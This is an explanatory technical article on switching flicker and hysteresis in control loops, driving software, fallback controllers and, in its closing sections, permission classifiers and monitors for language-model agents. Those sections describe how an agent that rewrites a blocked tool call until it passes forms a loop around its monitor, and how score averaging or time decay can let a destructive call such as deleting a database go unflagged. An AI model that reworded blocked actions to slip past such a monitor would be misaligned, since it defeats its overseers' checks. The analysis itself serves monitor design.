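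Tong, Grussler and Chong (2026), in *Unimodal self-oscillations and their sign-symmetry for discrete-time relay feedback systems*, studied on-off rules for systems in which the effect of each command fades over time. They proved that cycles with a single peak cannot occur if a command affects the signal within the same frame. Their proofs exclude some borderline signal patterns. A camera can record the effect of a command only in a later frame, so a robot's loop always has some delay. For delays of more than one frame, and effects that fade quickly at first and then more slowly, they proved that the period lies between twice the delay and four times the delay plus two frames. A three-frame delay therefore gives a period of 6 to 14 frames. This result covers only cycles at least as long as the delay, and shorter cycles can exist. In one example with a nine-frame delay, the same system could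 have a period of 2, 6 or 18 frames, depending on how it started.

### Infinitely fast switching

If the delay and the band are both zero, the formula gives a period of zero. The mode would then change infinitely often in a finite time, which control engineers call Zeno behaviour. This can also happen when the intervals between events shrink gradually. If a ball loses half its speed at each bounce and its first bounce lasts one second, the bounces last 1, ½, ¼ seconds and so on, so it bounces infinitely often within two seconds. A simulation that computes every bounce never gets past the two-second mark.

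A real robot cannot switch infinitely fast, because its program can change mode at most once per frame. But a faster camera lets it switch more often. If the only delay is one frame, the loop above changes mode every two frames, which is 5 times a second at ten frames a second and 50 times a second at a hundred. The swings in the score become smaller, but the brakes switch ten times as often. A band prevents this, because the score always takes time to cross it.

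### Small errors near a boundary

Sontag (1999), in *Stability and Stabilization*, analysed feedback loops with small measurement errors. For example, a dog that has to get round an obstacle to reach a cat can pass on the left or the right, so any rule that picks a direction from the dog's position alone must switch abruptly from one side to the other at some position.

Sontag's main example is a point that moves around a circle towards a target at the bottom. The obvious rule is to go clockwise from the right half and counterclockwise from the left. If the point is slightly left of the top but the sensor places it slightly right, the rule sends it clockwise, back towards the top. If the errors keep placing it on the wrong side, it hovers around the top and never reaches the target. The errors can be tiny, as long as the point starts close enough to the top and the rule takes readings often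 enough.

Whether a system has this problem depends on its Lyapunov functions. If there is a smooth one that some action lowers from every position, small measurement errors do no harm. The function's slope is almost the same at the measured position as at the true one, so an action that lowers the function at one also lowers it at the other. On the circle, the natural choice is the remaining distance to the target, which has a sharp peak at the top. An action that shortens the distance on the right of the peak lengthens it on the left. No smooth function can replace it, because any smooth function on a circle has zero slope at its highest point, so no movement from there lowers it at a steady rate.

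Sontag presents a theorem that a system has such a smooth function if and only if there is a memoryless rule that tolerates small errors, however often it takes readings. Abrupt changes in the rule are therefore not always a problem. For example, Sontag gives a three-variable system for which no continuous rule works but a discontinuous one tolerates small errors.

A controller with memory can solve the problem on the circle. It picks a direction and keeps to it, even if that direction is wrong, until the point is certainly away from the top. Suppose the error is at most 0.1 metres and the point moves at one metre a second. In the worst case, the point starts 0.1 metres to one side of the top and the controller sends it back across. The point has to travel 0.2 metres before every possible reading is on the new side, so the controller should hold its direction for more than 0.2 seconds. Sontag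 also describes a controller with more memory, which predicts the system's state with an internal model and corrects the prediction only when it differs substantially from the measurements.

Holding a direction works here because both directions lead to the target. But for the robot that tips its camera, holding either mode only delays the next change.

### Tests with and without hysteresis

Learned controllers can have the same weakness as the rule on the circle. In *Hysteresis-Based RL*, de Priester, Sanfelice and van de Wouw (2022) trained a simulated vehicle by trial and error to steer past an obstacle, then added errors of up to 0.1 to its measured sideways position. When the vehicle started 0.15 to either side of centre, it passed the obstacle on that side. From the centre, it kept switching between left and right and hit the obstacle. To prevent this, they trained two controllers for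 overlapping regions and switched between them with hysteresis.

Kussaba, Figueredo and colleagues (2017) compared the two kinds of rule in *Hybrid Kinematic Control for Rigid Body Pose Stabilization using Dual Quaternions*, using a simulated object that had to turn and move to a set position. A dual quaternion is a list of eight numbers that describes an object's orientation and position together. Each pose has two such descriptions, and the direction the object turns depends on which one the controller heads for. The discontinuous rule chose between them by the sign of a number, η, which lies between −1 and 1 and is zero when the object is half a turn from its goal.

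The object started at η = 0.001, with random noise in the measured value. The discontinuous rule chattered for up to 20 seconds, and the erratic turning this causes can also disturb the object's movement through space. The other rule stored its current choice and changed it only when η was at least 0.3 on the wrong side of zero. Kussaba and colleagues report that this rule did not chatter. They also proved that without noise it switches only a limited number of times, which rules out Zeno behaviour.

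The noise figures make this comparison harder to interpret. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.4 (variance 0.16). Near the start, about 23% of independent readings would have been far enough on the wrong side to cause a switch, so the hysteretic rule should also have switched several times. In further runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, wider bands produced fewer switches, as expected.

A band could also be too wide. In another run, the object started close to its goal but with the wrong choice stored. With a limit of 0.15, the controller corrected the choice, but with a limit of 0.95 it kept the wrong one and turned the object the long way round.

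A proof that a switching rule tolerates noise may not carry over to the program that implements it. Baños, Davó and Cánovas (2017), in *On the robustness of hybrid control systems to measurement noise*, point out that the usual theory allows a system exactly on a boundary either to switch or to continue, whereas a program has to do one or the other. In their simplest example, a point moves along a straight line that just touches the tip of a region, and any point inside that region must jump to a fixed spot away from the line. If the program continues at the tip, the point passes by, but the slightest measurement error can place it inside the region and make it jump. Under the theory, this is a small disturbance because jumping was also allowed, but the program would never have jumped without the error. They propose a stricter condition that guarantees robustness whether the program always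 switches or always continues at the boundary.

### When a language model fixes one rule by breaking another

A similar loop can occur when a language model proposes an answer, a program checks it against fixed rules, and the model revises whatever the program rejects. If the revision breaks a different rule, the next revision may bring back the original mistake.

Zhang (2026), in *Harness as an Asset*, tested this in April 2026 with a design problem for an automated car. The car is travelling at 120 kilometres an hour when heavy rain cuts its sensor range to 30 metres, and the model has to choose the speed the car should reach in five seconds. To stop within 30 metres, the car must slow to 55 kilometres an hour or less. But braking is limited to 2 metres per second squared to protect the traffic behind, so the car cannot get below 84 in that time, and no speed satisfies both rules.

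GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, failed in all 20 runs, although it had five attempts in each and received the checker's error message after every attempt. The most common answers were 55, 84, 55, 84 and 55, in that order. Some runs included other speeds, such as 70 and 110.

Zhang's own system, the Convergent AI Agent Framework (CAAF), splits a task among several model calls and checks the results with ordinary code. When a value passes its checks, CAAF locks it as read-only so that later revisions can't change it. On the car problem, CAAF recognised the contradiction and stopped on the first pass in all 20 runs. In a solvable version, where a sensor range of 90 metres allowed any speed from 84 to about 95, it found a valid speed on the first attempt in all 20 runs. Locking did not affect either result, because there were no revisions.

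Zhang's evidence for locking comes mainly from a second problem, the design of a chemical reactor under seven rules, three of which cannot all be met. The reaction must convert at least 95% of the material, leave at most 2% impurity and take at most 120 seconds, but meeting the first two requirements takes about 157 seconds. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, could call a program that checked every rule exactly. It still used all eight attempts in each of 20 runs, swinging between too little conversion and too much impurity. CAAF with the same model detected the contradiction in all 20 runs.

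Zhang attributes the difference to locking and to feedback on which way to change a value and by how much. But CAAF also divides the task and has a separate reviewer that can declare a problem unsolvable, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of locking. The larger Claude Opus 4, with extended reasoning and the same checking program, found the three conflicting rules in all 20 runs without locking.

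Locking should help most when the rules are compatible and concern different values. Suppose an agent plans a trip and has found a flight that arrives on time. Locking the flight prevents the agent from swapping it for a late one when trying to cut the hotel bill. But if the flight leaves too little money for any hotel, locking it rules out the only solution, which is a cheaper flight. The system then needs a way to unlock the flight or report that it is stuck.

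### Breaking the loop

One remedy is to predict how an action will change the score before switching. Suppose engineers know that the robot's score drops by 0.2 when braking tips the camera. The program can add 0.2 back while the robot is stopped. The pedestrian then scores 0.6 whether the robot is driving or stopped, so the robot stays stopped. If the person leaves and the raw score falls to 0.1, the corrected score is 0.3 and the robot drives on. But the correction has to match the real effect. If the camera no longer tips and a lamp post scores 0.35, the program raises the score to 0.55 and the robot stays stopped with no pedestrian there.

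Predicting only the delay would make the flicker worse. If the robot braked 0.1 seconds early so that the score reversed direction exactly at 0.5, the delay would drop out of the period formula and the robot would switch more often. The robot also has to predict what the score will do after the switch.

If no action can satisfy the rules, someone has to change them. CAAF stops and gives a person a list of options with their consequences. In the car problem, one option is to raise the braking limit to 3.6 metres per second squared, which allows 55 kilometres an hour. Once the person approves it, the system needs only one more pass. When the rules are formulas, a solver can also check for contradictions before the model proposes anything. Limiting the number of attempts also stops the loop, but the last draft still breaks a rule, so the system must not use it.

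The third remedy is an intermediate action. Suppose the robot creeps forward when the score is between 0.45 and 0.55, and that creeping keeps the score steady. The rising score enters this zone at 0.45, reaches 0.50 during the 0.1-second delay, and stays there. The zone only has to be wider than the 0.05 the score moves during the delay. Creeping must also be safe with a person nearby, since the robot may creep for a long time.

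The faster the signal responds to a command, the wider the "do nothing" zone must be. In one of Tong and colleagues' examples, the signal reached 90% of its final value as soon as a delayed command took effect, and a full command could move it at most 1.11 from the centre. With a three-frame delay, the zone had to extend 0.89 to each side to stop the basic cycle. When it extended only 0.8 to each side, the signal jumped across it, and they still found four different oscillations.

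An intermediate value does not help when the rules contradict each other. At 70 kilometres an hour, the car in Zhang's problem could not have stopped within its sensor range and would have had to brake harder than the limit allowed.

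## Driving systems and robots

Some driving software contains a loop like the one between the robot's brakes and its camera. For example, a car may require a longer following distance at higher speeds and brake when the gap is too short. Braking lowers its speed and therefore the distance it needs, so the same gap becomes long enough. The car then speeds up, which makes the gap too short again.

### A following distance that changes with speed

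Li, Liu and Chen (2026), in *An HMDP-MPC Decision-making Framework with Adaptive Safety Margins and Hysteresis*, designed a planner that chooses lanes and speeds and breaks this loop. It takes the required gap from a standard traffic model:

d₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

In this formula, v is the car's speed, Δv is how much faster it is than the car ahead, d₀ is the gap in standing traffic, T is the target following time, a is the car's maximum acceleration and b is a comfortable rate of braking. Suppose d₀ is 2 metres, T is 1.5 seconds, and a and b are both 2 metres per second squared. A car travelling at 20 metres a second behind one travelling at 18 needs a gap of 42 metres. If it slows by 1 metre a second, it needs only about 35 metres.

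The planner makes a decision every 0.4 seconds and predicts the gaps for the next 1.2 seconds. It sets a hard minimum gap by adding an allowance for uncertainty about the other car's position to the required gap. It also uses a margin, ε, which grows with the required gap but stays between 6 and 22 metres. When any predicted gap falls below the minimum plus ε, the planner enters a corrective mode and tries to widen the gap. It leaves this mode only when the gap reaches the minimum plus 1.4ε, so the entry and exit thresholds are 2.4 to 8.8 metres apart.

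The band alone would not end the loop, because both thresholds shrink as the car slows. Li and colleagues therefore freeze the release distance at its value when the corrective mode began. In the example, with a 6-metre margin and no allowance for uncertainty, the corrective mode begins below 48 metres and ends at 50.4. A car 47 metres behind the other therefore starts to slow. If the release distance were recalculated when the car reached 19 metres a second, it would be 43.7 metres, and the car would leave the corrective mode although the gap had hardly changed. With the frozen value, the car stays in the corrective mode until the gap grows to 50.4 metres.

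In a simulated scenario, the planner without hysteresis switched between braking, cruising and accelerating 33 times, while the full version switched once and finished its lane change sooner. Because the baseline had no hysteresis at all, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from freezing the threshold.

Li and colleagues then ran 8,050 random trials in 18 kinds of traffic and recorded four collisions, or 0.05%. They attribute these to a lower-level controller that sometimes failed to carry out the planner's commands. They did not run the planner without hysteresis in these trials, so the low collision rate is not evidence that hysteresis helped. The paper gives two versions of the release rule. The switching formula requires only one predicted gap to exceed the release distance, but the explanation requires all of them to. The second version better guards against leaving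 too early.

### Parked cars that seem to move

The decision about whether an object is moving or parked can also flicker. A lidar detector draws a box around each object, and the box shifts slightly from one scan to the next even if the object is parked. The tracking software registers the shift as motion, the prediction software extends that motion into the car's path, and the planner brakes for a parked car. Autoware's standard remedy is a minimum speed, below which a vehicle counts as stationary. But in one test drive, a car parked at the kerb appeared to be merging into the lane at 5 metres a second.

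Schröder, Marcinkus and Lienkamp (2026), in *Taming Perception Jitter*, replaced the speed rule with a statistical test. They trained the detector to estimate the standard deviation of its own position error for each box. Their classifier collects several detections of the same object, splits them into an older and a newer half, and compares the average positions m₁ and m₂:

z = |m₁ − m₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

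Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the average error variances that the detector predicts for each half. The formula treats each half as a single observation because errors in successive scans resemble each other. The classifier calculates z for each of two horizontal directions and labels the object as moving if the larger value exceeds 1.96. Otherwise it sets the object's speed to zero and uses its average position.

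The test requires more movement when the detector is less certain. If the standard deviation is 0.1 metres in both halves, the average position has to change by 0.28 metres. If the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the average position has to change by 0.83 metres.

The classifier makes its first decision after two detections, which are 0.1 seconds apart at ten scans a second, and then extends the window to ten. With a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, it would first label anything slower than 2.8 metres a second as stationary. With ten detections, this limit falls to about 0.55 metres a second. But if the standard deviation is 0.3 metres, the limit is still 1.7 metres a second, which is faster than most people walk. The planner would still receive updated positions for a pedestrian labelled stationary, but it wouldn't predict where the pedestrian was going.

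On nuScenes, a public driving dataset, the new test did no better than the speed rule. Average precision for vehicles was 0.94 with the test and 0.95 with the speed rule, and for pedestrians it was 0.98 with both. On the road, Schröder and colleagues report substantially fewer false movements and unnecessary stops, but they give no counts because nobody had labelled which objects really moved. They attribute the difference to the vehicles in the recordings. Vehicles in nuScenes were either nearly still with a low z or clearly moving with a high one, so both rules separated them. The team's own recordings also contained a "jitter band" of vehicles with a noticeable apparent speed but a low or moderate z, which the speed rule labelled as moving.

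The threshold of 1.96 gives a 5% false-alarm rate in one direction, but taking the larger of two independent values raises the rate to almost 10%. On the team's own data, the detector also underestimated its sideways error. If the true standard deviation were twice the predicted one, a parked car would exceed 1.96 sideways in about a third of tests. Schröder and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold needs manual tuning. Since the rule has no hysteresis, an object with a z near 1.96 can alternate between "moving" and "parked".

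### Holding a traffic light's colour

Traffic lights change in a known order, and driving software can use this to reject impossible readings. Apollo's *Traffic Light Perception*, the documentation for version 2.0, describes a classifier that gives probabilities for red, yellow, green and black. It reports the most likely colour if its probability is high enough, and otherwise reports black, meaning uncertain. A component called the Reviser then corrects the result. If the reading is uncertain but the light's colour had been certain for some time, the Reviser keeps that colour. It also changes any yellow that follows red to red until the light turns green.

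These rules fill gaps, but they don't filter out confident mistakes. The Reviser forwards a definite red or green immediately, so a single false green at a red light gets through. The stored colour can also be out of date. If glare makes a green light unreadable just before it turns red, the software may keep reporting green.

Autoware holds the decision steady rather than the colour. Its *Traffic Light* documentation says the car ignores a stop signal until it has lasted for a set time, "to prevent chattering". The setting, `stop_time_hysteresis`, is a confirmation timer despite its name. It delays stopping but not driving on, and at 50 kilometres an hour each tenth of a second adds 1.4 metres before the car starts to brake. If a single green reading restarts the timer, a red light that the classifier misreads as green every few frames could keep the car driving. When a light's last reading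 is too old, Autoware treats it as a stop signal, whereas Apollo can keep an old green.

At a yellow light, a car must choose whether to stop or continue, and it cannot safely change that choice partway through. A slow car always stops. A faster one calculates whether it can stop before the line within its normal braking limits, and whether it can pass the line before the yellow ends. It stops if it can do both, and makes an emergency stop with relaxed braking limits if it can do neither.

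In Autoware's *behavior velocity virtual traffic light module*, a car that has stopped within a set distance of its stop point stays where it is, even if it stopped for another reason. Without this rule, a car that stopped slightly short might start again, drive the remaining distance and brake.

Intersections don't move, so software can wait longer before accepting that one is there. Sample settings in NVIDIA's *DriveWorks SDK Reference*, the documentation for the chip company's driving software, require 15 frames of detections before the software reports an intersection and 15 frames without any before it stops reporting it. Each wait lasts about half a second, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 7 metres.

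*Using Temporal Filters For Automated Real-time Classification* (Sivaraman, Sah and Avadhanam, 2021), a patent application from NVIDIA, describes a filter that normally combines 20 or more outputs of a classifier. If a separate check of only about five outputs finds that the top label has changed, the filter gives less weight to older scores for the two labels involved and treats all other labels as before. This reduces the delay after a real change, but a flickering label could trigger the same check, so the filter might smooth least when the score is noisiest. The application gives no test results.

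### Rules that combine hundreds of readings

Fränzle and Hein (2024), in *Safer Than Perception*, consider a car that must enter the oncoming lane to get round an obstacle. The software divides the road into grid cells, and the rule allows the manoeuvre only if no relevant cell contains a pedestrian, a car or a motorcycle. Even in their small example, this condition combines 635 separate readings.

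Suppose each reading gives a false alarm in one frame in a thousand, independently of the others. On an empty road, all 635 readings would be clear in only 53% of frames, so the permission to overtake would change in about half of all frames. In practice, false alarms often occur together, which would make the permission change less often.

Fränzle and Hein propose rewriting the rule using facts that always hold in the real world. For instance, if every road user fills at least a two-by-two block of cells, the rule could ignore a detection unless a neighbouring cell reports the same kind of object. Under the same assumptions, false alarms would block the manoeuvre in only 0.11% of frames, and the permission would change about once every 44 seconds at ten frames a second.

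The rewritten rule misses more real objects. If the detector recognises each of an object's four cells 90% of the time, the original rule misses the object in 0.01% of frames and the new one in 2%. Fränzle and Hein therefore treat the choice of rule as an optimisation problem. They limit how often the car may wrongly start the manoeuvre, and look for the version that allows the manoeuvre most often when it is safe.

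### Handing over to a simpler controller

Engineers can also let a learned controller drive with a simpler program as a backup, usually in a Simplex architecture. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its parts as a primary controller that isn't fully verified, a backup controller, and a monitor that switches to the backup when the system is about to break a safety limit. The backup can be as simple as the fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre in Auto GCAS, which keeps military aircraft from flying into the ground. Zheng and colleagues recommend the same arrangement for machines that use large general-purpose AI models, and they point out that the backup needn't be as capable as the main controller.

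Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, note that in the traditional design the backup controller keeps control permanently once it takes over. This latch prevents flicker, but one brief error by the learned controller ends the mission. They added a rule for returning control to the learned controller.

One example is a rover with a learned controller and a backup that brakes as hard as it can. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the backup can prevent a collision as long as the braking distance, v²/(2a), is shorter than the distance to the nearest obstacle. A monitor switches to the backup if the learned controller's next command would break this condition within one time step.

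Suppose the rover brakes at 2 metres per second squared and the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds. The rover is driving towards a wall at 1.5 metres a second, and its distance from the wall exceeds its braking distance by a margin of 10 centimetres. Another step at this speed would use up 15 centimetres, so the monitor brakes. The margin stays at 10 centimetres during braking, because the distance to the wall and the braking distance shrink by the same amount. After three steps the speed is 0.9 metres a second. Another step at that speed would use only 9 centimetres, so braking is no longer necessary. If the monitor returned control at this point, the learned controller would drive on for one step and reduce the margin to 1 centimetre, and the monitor would take over again.

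The return condition therefore has to be stricter than the opposite of the takeover condition. Phan and colleagues suggest simulating the learned controller for a number of steps and returning control only if no takeover would occur in that time. In the example, a controller that still heads for the wall fails this test, and one that would turn away passes. A simpler option is to wait until the system is a set distance from the takeover boundary. The choice of steps or distance made little difference in their experiments. However, their formula for the simpler option uses the distance to the farthest point at which a takeover would occur, when it should use the distance to the nearest.

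*SOTER* (2018), a programming framework for drones and other robots, uses a "safe" region and a smaller "safer" region inside it. A safe controller takes over if any possible command could carry the drone out of the safe region within two checking periods. It gives control back only in the safer region, where no command could carry the drone out of the safe region in that time. The safe controller must also be able to bring the drone to the safer region from anywhere in the safe one, or it might never give control back.

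*SOTER* proves that the advanced controller keeps control for at least one checking period after each return. This is weak protection against flicker because the monitor decides only once per period anyway, every 150 milliseconds in one code example. Most of the protection comes from the gap between the takeover boundary and the safer region. A narrower gap lets the advanced controller fly more of the time but makes frequent switching more likely, and *SOTER* leaves this choice to the programmer.

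### A delivery robot with two backups

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested a fallback system called Simplex on a real delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its planned path. They chose it over two alternatives. One is a safety filter, which corrects each command as little as possible, but near the edge of the safe region small fluctuations can switch the correction on and off, which wears out the motors. The other blends the commands of two controllers, which avoids sudden changes, but the commands can cancel each other out.

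The robot has two backup controllers. One drives at up to 1 metre a second and can recover from a wider range of positions, and the other drives at up to 1.5 metres a second. The monitor predicts where the learned controller's command will take the robot, and takes over if neither backup is guaranteed to recover from there. During a recovery, the monitor may change only to a backup with a shorter guaranteed recovery time. With two backups, it can make at most one change per recovery, so control cannot flicker between them. Control returns to the learned controller only once the robot is inside a much smaller region around the path.

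The team injected steering faults while the robot drove in circles of three sizes. The table shows the total results for each backup alone and for both together.

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Takeovers | Times the robot left the 1-metre limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.50 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

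In a simulation with the same simplified equations as the proofs, predicting 0.05 seconds ahead was enough in all 1,000 runs of each set-up. The real robot needed to predict 0.75 seconds ahead because the equations leave out effects such as wheel slip and slow motors. In three runs on an urban track, with a prediction of 0.6 seconds and a neural network that had learned from a human driver, the robot stayed within 0.42 metres of its path. The backups took over three times in total, for about a second at most, not counting activations at the start and end of the track.

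Jäger and colleagues also added a hysteresis ratio, which shrinks the return region further. In simulation, ratios of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 made no systematic difference to how far the robot strayed. This is weak evidence that hysteresis is unnecessary, because the test did not measure how often control switched between controllers. Even at a ratio of 1.0, the return region was much smaller than the region in which the learned controller could drive.

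Switching seems to have been more frequent than the team intended. On the widest circle, with a prediction of 0.5 seconds, each of the three set-ups had 25 to 28 takeovers, although the team injected at most 10 faults into each. Some faults probably caused several takeovers. The return rule checks only whether the robot is close to its path, so control could go back to a controller whose steering was still faulty. Phan and colleagues' simulation test would catch such a fault if the simulation reproduced it.

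Jäger and colleagues argue that any switching inside the return region is stable because the controllers share a common Lyapunov function. But they proved that the function decreases only under the backup controllers, and the learned controller can still increase it. Safety therefore depends on the monitor switching to a backup controller in time. To do that, the monitor needs the robot's true state, which Phan and colleagues assume is available. If a classifier stops detecting a pedestrian, the monitor has no obstacle to react to and leaves the learned controller running.

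### Testing the whole system

The effect of a perception error depends on when it happens and on the planner that receives it. *PEM* (2023), which models such errors for virtual tests of automated vehicles, concludes that no measure of perception quality suits every driving policy. Engineers therefore have to run the classifier and the rules together to find flicker.

The easiest way to compare two versions of a rule is to replay the same recorded sensor data through both and count the mode changes. The comparison is fair, but the recording doesn't react to the new decisions. If the new version brakes earlier, the recorded scene still approaches at the old speed, so the test can't reveal a feedback loop between braking and perception. The recording also has to contain the problem. For example, an engineer who had tested Schröder and colleagues' classifier only on nuScenes would have seen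 no reason to install it.

Engineers can also write down how labels should behave over time and have a program check a log against these requirements. *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles* (2022) proposes a formal language for this, and points out that tracking software can detect wrong labels but cannot assess how frequent or severe they are. A requirement might be that the label "pedestrian", once given, lasts at least three frames unless the person leaves the view. The ten scores from the pedestrian behind the van break it three times, because the label lasts two frames, then two, then one. A detector that never reports anybody would meet this requirement, so engineers need a second one, such as that the label must appear within five frames of a person coming into view.

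A third method predicts behaviour from the classifier's confusion matrix, a table of how often it gives each label to each kind of object. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, combine the matrix with the controller's rules to form a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their example is a car approaching a stretch of pavement that may hold a pedestrian, another object or nothing. At each position and speed, the probability of moving to a given next state is the sum of the probabilities of the labels that would make the controller choose that move. Existing software then calculates how likely the car is to meet its requirements to stop just before the stretch if a pedestrian is there, and not to stop otherwise.

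Badithela and colleagues found that maximising recall (the share of pedestrians that the classifier recognises) is not always the best way to meet such requirements. For example, suppose the delivery robot sees a crossing for ten frames and stops at the first "pedestrian" label. One classifier recognises 90% of pedestrians and gives a false alarm in 5% of empty frames. Another recognises 99% but gives a false alarm in 20%. If errors are independent between frames, the robot almost certainly stops for a real person with either classifier, but it stops needlessly at 40% of empty crossings with the first and 89% with the second.

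Real errors tend to come in runs, so both classifiers would miss more people than this calculation suggests. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) uses separate test images for each state of the system, so error rates can vary between states. These rates still don't capture how long an error lasts.

*Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (2025) models this duration directly. In its adaptive cruise control study, the detector switches at random between seeing and missing, with a set rate for each change. Engineers must know these rates beforehand to use the method, but the rates can vary with weather, traffic and light.

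Two detectors with the same error rate can lose a pedestrian for very different lengths of time. Suppose the first loses a detected pedestrian at a rate of 0.5 per second and finds a lost one at a rate of 4.5 per second. It detects the pedestrian 90% of the time, and its gaps last 0.22 seconds on average. A second detector with rates of 0.05 and 0.45 also detects the pedestrian 90% of the time and flickers a tenth as often, but its gaps last 2.2 seconds on average. During an average gap, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second travels 33 centimetres with the first detector and 3.3 metres with the second.

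## Language-model agents with rule-based permissions

A language-model agent carries out a task by sending commands, called tool calls, to other software, for example to read a file, run a test or send an email. The next call may follow after one second, or after a night of waiting for somebody's approval. A delay set in calls is therefore not equivalent to one set in seconds, as it would be for a camera that delivers frames at a steady rate.

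Many agents go from score to rule to action, as the delivery robot does. A learned monitor scores each message or tool call, and a fixed policy then allows it, blocks it, asks a person or passes the conversation to another model. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that works this way. Anthropic says the user's own "deny" and "ask" rules run first. These rules use no score, so they cannot flicker. A classifier then checks the remaining calls and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's working environment. After a block, the agent usually finds a safer way or asks the user. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, return the agent to manual approval.

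The limit of three blocks in a row is a confirmation timer that counts steps. The limit of twenty blocks in total is a counter that never goes down, so false alarms alone will reach it in a long enough session. If the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of harmless calls, independently, the twentieth wrong block comes after about 2,000 calls on average, while three in a row take about a million. But wrong blocks probably cluster, because an agent often responds to a block by trying something similar. If the call after a wrong block has an 80% chance of being blocked too, three in a row occur about every 160 calls.

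### What differs from a camera stream

Agents produce few samples. The coding runs in one 2026 study had 25 to 59 actions each, while the delivery robot's camera takes that many frames in six seconds. An engineer cannot estimate the noise in a score from such a short log, and a rule that waits for five confirmations may use up a fifth of the run.

Averaging scores over successive tool calls can hide a dangerous call, because the calls may have nothing in common. Averaging cancels noise in video because neighbouring frames show the same pedestrian. Suppose an agent lists the files in four folders, each call scoring 0.05, and then deletes a database, which scores 0.95. The five-call average is 0.23, so a rule that blocks calls scoring above 0.5 would allow the deletion.

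The agent's next call also depends on whether the last one was allowed. An agent that rewrites a blocked call until it passes creates a feedback loop, like the one between the robot's brakes and its camera, that more smoothing would not end.

Finally, many of an agent's actions are permanent. If flicker lets the delivery robot drive for one frame, it rolls 15 centimetres and can brake again, but an email sent because a score dipped below its threshold for one call cannot be unsent. The flip rate is therefore a poor measure of the danger, since a monitor whose verdict flipped only once in a month may have flipped on the call that deleted the backups.

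### A monitor that forgets by the clock

The irregular timing has a less obvious effect on monitors that add up evidence. In *Bistable by Construction*, Modgil (2026) studied a monitor that keeps a "frustration" score for a coding agent. Eight fixed rules translate each action into changes in the score, which otherwise decays towards a resting value of 0.10, halving its distance from that value every 150 seconds. The monitor raises an alarm at every action for which the score is at least 0.7.

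Modgil replayed 20 recorded runs of an agent working on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of real software bugs. The recordings had no timestamps, so Modgil inserted the same interval before every action and repeated the replay with nine intervals between 0 and 600 seconds. A second trigger used the same number but fired only when that number rose through 0.7, and could fire again only after it had fallen below 0.5. Engineers call this an edge trigger with hysteresis.

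| Interval between actions | Runs that ever reached 0.7 | Median alarms per run, alarm at every action | Median alarms per run, edge trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 1 s | 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 s | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 s | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 s | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 s | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 s or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At intervals of up to one second, the first trigger raised alarms constantly. Once the number reached 0.7 in a run, it stayed there until the end. At intervals of 60 seconds or more, the monitor raised almost no alarms, although one run still had a single alarm at 60 seconds. The agent behaved identically in every row.

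Simple arithmetic explains the change. At the threshold, the number is 0.6 above its resting value. In one second it loses 0.46% of that distance, or about 0.003. In 60 seconds it loses 24%, or 0.145. The agent's actions raised it by 0.015 to 0.036 on average, which is far more than the first loss and far less than the second. If r is the average rise per action, the two balance at an interval of

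−(150 / ln 2) · ln(1 − r/0.6) seconds

This gives about 5 to 13 seconds, which is the right order of magnitude. But the formula predicted the correct range for only 8 of the 20 runs, because it uses the average of the rises, which come in bursts.

Modgil then checked whether the effect came from the elaborate "frustration" model by testing a much simpler monitor, which added 0.15 for each error and used the same 150-second half-life. It too alarmed constantly in all 20 runs at an interval of zero, and its score never reached 0.7 at intervals of 60 seconds or more. A version of Page's cumulative sum, which subtracts 0.10 per action and ignores the clock, produced identical alarms across all nine intervals.

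That sum did not depend on elapsed time, but it was still not a good detector. It raised 26 alarms per run, apparently the median, in runs of 25 to 59 actions. Errors occurred in 9% to 64% of actions, so in nearly every run the sum grew faster than the subtraction reduced it. Page's method needs a subtraction larger than the normal error rate, and 0.10 was too small for these agents.

The edge trigger fired between zero and three times per run in every condition. In a live run of 32 actions, it fired once, while the ordinary trigger was on for 25 actions. At short intervals this was a large improvement, because hysteresis ended the constant alarm. At long intervals neither trigger fired, because decay had removed so much of the evidence that the score never reached 0.7.

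### How fast real agents act

Modgil timed five debugging runs with a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 mini, to find out which row of the table applies. The median interval was 1.53 seconds, 90% of intervals were at most 2.33 seconds, and the longest was 15.87 seconds, which puts these runs near the top of the table. A "frustration" score of 1, the maximum, takes about 88 seconds without new events to fall below 0.7, so no pause in these runs was long enough to end an alarm at that score.

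Modgil also replayed the 20 recordings with these real sequences of intervals to see whether uneven timing would cause flicker. In 19 runs the number crossed the threshold at most once. In the other run, it was hovering near 0.7 when the longest pause came, and it crossed twice in three of five sequences. When Modgil stretched the intervals to bring each run close to its own tipping point, 9 of the 20 runs crossed more than once, up to four times. This kind of monitor therefore flickers only when the agent works at a speed close to the tipping point, and it is more likely to fail by alarming constantly or staying silent.

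The study began with a mistake in Modgil's earlier paper, which had reported the constant alarm and attributed it to frustration building up faster than it decays. An audit showed that the software had passed a time step of zero between actions, so the frustration value had never decayed.

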